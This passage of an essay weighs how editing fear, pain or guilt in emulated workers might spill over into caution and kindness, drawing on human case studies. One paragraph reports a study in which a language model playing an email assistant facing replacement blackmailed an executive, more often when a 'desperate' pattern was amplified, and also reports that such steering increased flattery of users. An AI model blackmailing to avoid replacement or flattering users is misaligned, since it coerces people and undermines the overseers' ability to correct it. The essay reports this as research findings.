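Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, compared cells grown from her skin with cells from four other women. In hers, 797 genes were at least twice as active and 348 were at most half as active. One of the more active genes, BDNF, has antidepressant effects. Her cells also closed a scratch in a laboratory dish faster. With only one patient, some of these differences must be ordinary variation between people, and skin cells are a poor guide to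 the brain. Still, the breadth of the effects may explain why her condition has been hard to reproduce. Companies have developed many drugs that block FAAH, but none has reached patients. A participant in one trial died, and researchers later attributed the death to the drug's effects on other targets.

Much about Cameron is ordinary. She sweats normally in the heat, was fit and active apart from her arthritis, and has a husband and two children. Her happiness also shows that unpleasant feelings can be very weak without pleasant ones fading too, as they often do on antidepressants. Her case suggests that a person can live well with little pain or anxiety. But Habib and colleagues report no test of her empathy, moral judgment or decisions, so her case is almost no evidence about whether her conscience or her judgment of risk differs from other people's.

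### Pain that doesn't matter

In pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, people feel pain but don't mind it. They can say where a pinprick is and that it hurts, but they don't pull away, and some smile or laugh. Marcelo Berthier and colleagues (1988) described six such patients, all with damage that included the insula. Some of them also did not react to threatening gestures.

The usual explanation is that pain has two parts, the sensation and its unpleasantness, and that these patients have lost the unpleasantness. Bastiaansen and colleagues describe a similar division in the brain, where somatosensory areas register the sensation while the anterior insula and anterior cingulate cortex process how unpleasant it is. The philosopher Colin Klein (2015) thinks instead that the patients have stopped caring about their bodies, which would explain why threats don't bother them either.

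If Klein is right, an edit that stopped pain from mattering would also make a worker careless with its body. That carelessness might be harmless in a translator with a simulated body, but not in an emulation steering a robot among people. The edit would also make complaints harder to interpret, because a worker could truthfully say that something hurt without suffering.

### Four ways to edit fear

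Suppose an emulated crane operator sees a gust of wind swing a load towards the people below and becomes afraid. The operator's heart races, and a feeling of dread makes the operator lower the load and refuse to lift the next one until the wind drops. Someone editing the emulation could change what triggers the fear, the bodily response, the feeling of dread or its influence on the operator's choices.

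| What the editor changes | What happens in the cab | What else might change |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The swinging load no longer causes fear | Little, if the edit covers only swinging loads; learning about people and rewards, if it weakens the amygdala |
| Bodily response | The operator's heart stays steady | Probably little, though the operator may be slower to notice tiredness or strain |
| Felt experience | The operator reacts but feels no dread | Caution may end as soon as the load stops swinging |
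| Influence on choice | The operator feels dread and lifts the next load anyway | Concern for other people may lose influence too |

A narrow change to the trigger looks like the most contained edit. It is less clear whether an editor could remove a whole class of fears, such as all fear of people, without changing other fears. *Oxytocin Reduces Subjective Fear in Naturalistic Social Contexts* reports that the hormone oxytocin reduced fear of social situations. A program identified who had taken oxytocin from their brain activity with 66% accuracy for social scenes and 63% for other scenes. Only the first figure was statistically significant, but the two are too close to be good evidence that the hormone affects only social fear.

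Changing the bodily response would probably do the least harm, since people whose nerves send the brain little feedback from the body still make good decisions. It might also do little good, since the twins who barely noticed small changes in their heartbeat still became anxious when the drug was strong enough.

An editor who wanted to spare the operator misery would target the felt experience. Kauvar's participants still blinked under ketamine, so an operator who felt no dread might still stop the crane at once. But if the feeling persists after the danger has passed, as it seemed to in the mice, an operator without it might go back to work too soon. The operator would also have no bad feeling about the site to mention to a supervisor.

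Weakening fear's influence on choice is the most dangerous approach. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex seems to help weigh fear against everything else a person wants, and damage there makes people worse at managing risk and less willing to make an effort to help strangers. Weakening fear at that stage could therefore easily weaken kindness too. It would also be cruel, because the person would still feel the dread.

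### What an emulation would make easier

Unlike a surgeon, someone editing an emulation could remove a tenth of its fear, or remove fear only during working hours, and then undo the edit. The editor could also target individual neurons, or shorten the activity that follows the first fast response to a threat without changing that response.

Researchers have tried a graded, reversible edit of this general kind on a language model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling 171 different emotions, and recorded the internal activity that went with each one. They then strengthened or weakened these patterns while the model played an email assistant that had learned that a company executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model blackmailed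 him in 72% of runs when they strengthened the pattern for "desperate", and never when they strengthened "calm". Weakening "nervous" also led to more blackmail, with few moral reservations in the model's written reasoning. In other tests, strengthening "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to flatter users, and weakening them made it harsher. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) explains that the blackmail experiment used an early, unreleased version of the model, which blackmailed in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios when its patterns were left unchanged. The patterns also respond to the emotions of any character in a text, and seem to follow the current passage rather than a lasting mood. None of this shows that the model feels anything, and *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) cautions that it may only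 have absorbed how people write about emotions. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how such edits can spread than of what they would do to a person.

Precise tools would not help much if the emotions themselves overlap. As a crude picture, suppose that fear and guilt are each a pattern of activity across many neurons, and that *c* measures how similar the two patterns are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If an editor deletes everything that matches the fear pattern, the share of guilt that survives is:

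1 − c²

Deleting fear leaves 91% of the guilt if *c* is 0.3, 64% if it is 0.6, and only 19% if it is 0.9. Halving the fear instead would leave 82% of the guilt when *c* is 0.6. Real brains are not this simple, and nobody knows what *c* would be for any two emotions in a person.

The editor would also have to find the right pattern, relying partly on the worker's own account of its feelings, which the edit might distort. The emulation would have to include the brain's chemistry. A model without anandamide, for instance, could not reproduce Cameron's calm.

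Even a perfectly reversible edit would leave behind memories of the time spent without the emotion. Suppose the crane operator lifts loads without fear through a month of windy days and happens to hurt nobody. The editor can restore the fear exactly as it was, but the operator will still remember that month and may conclude that the fear was exaggerated.
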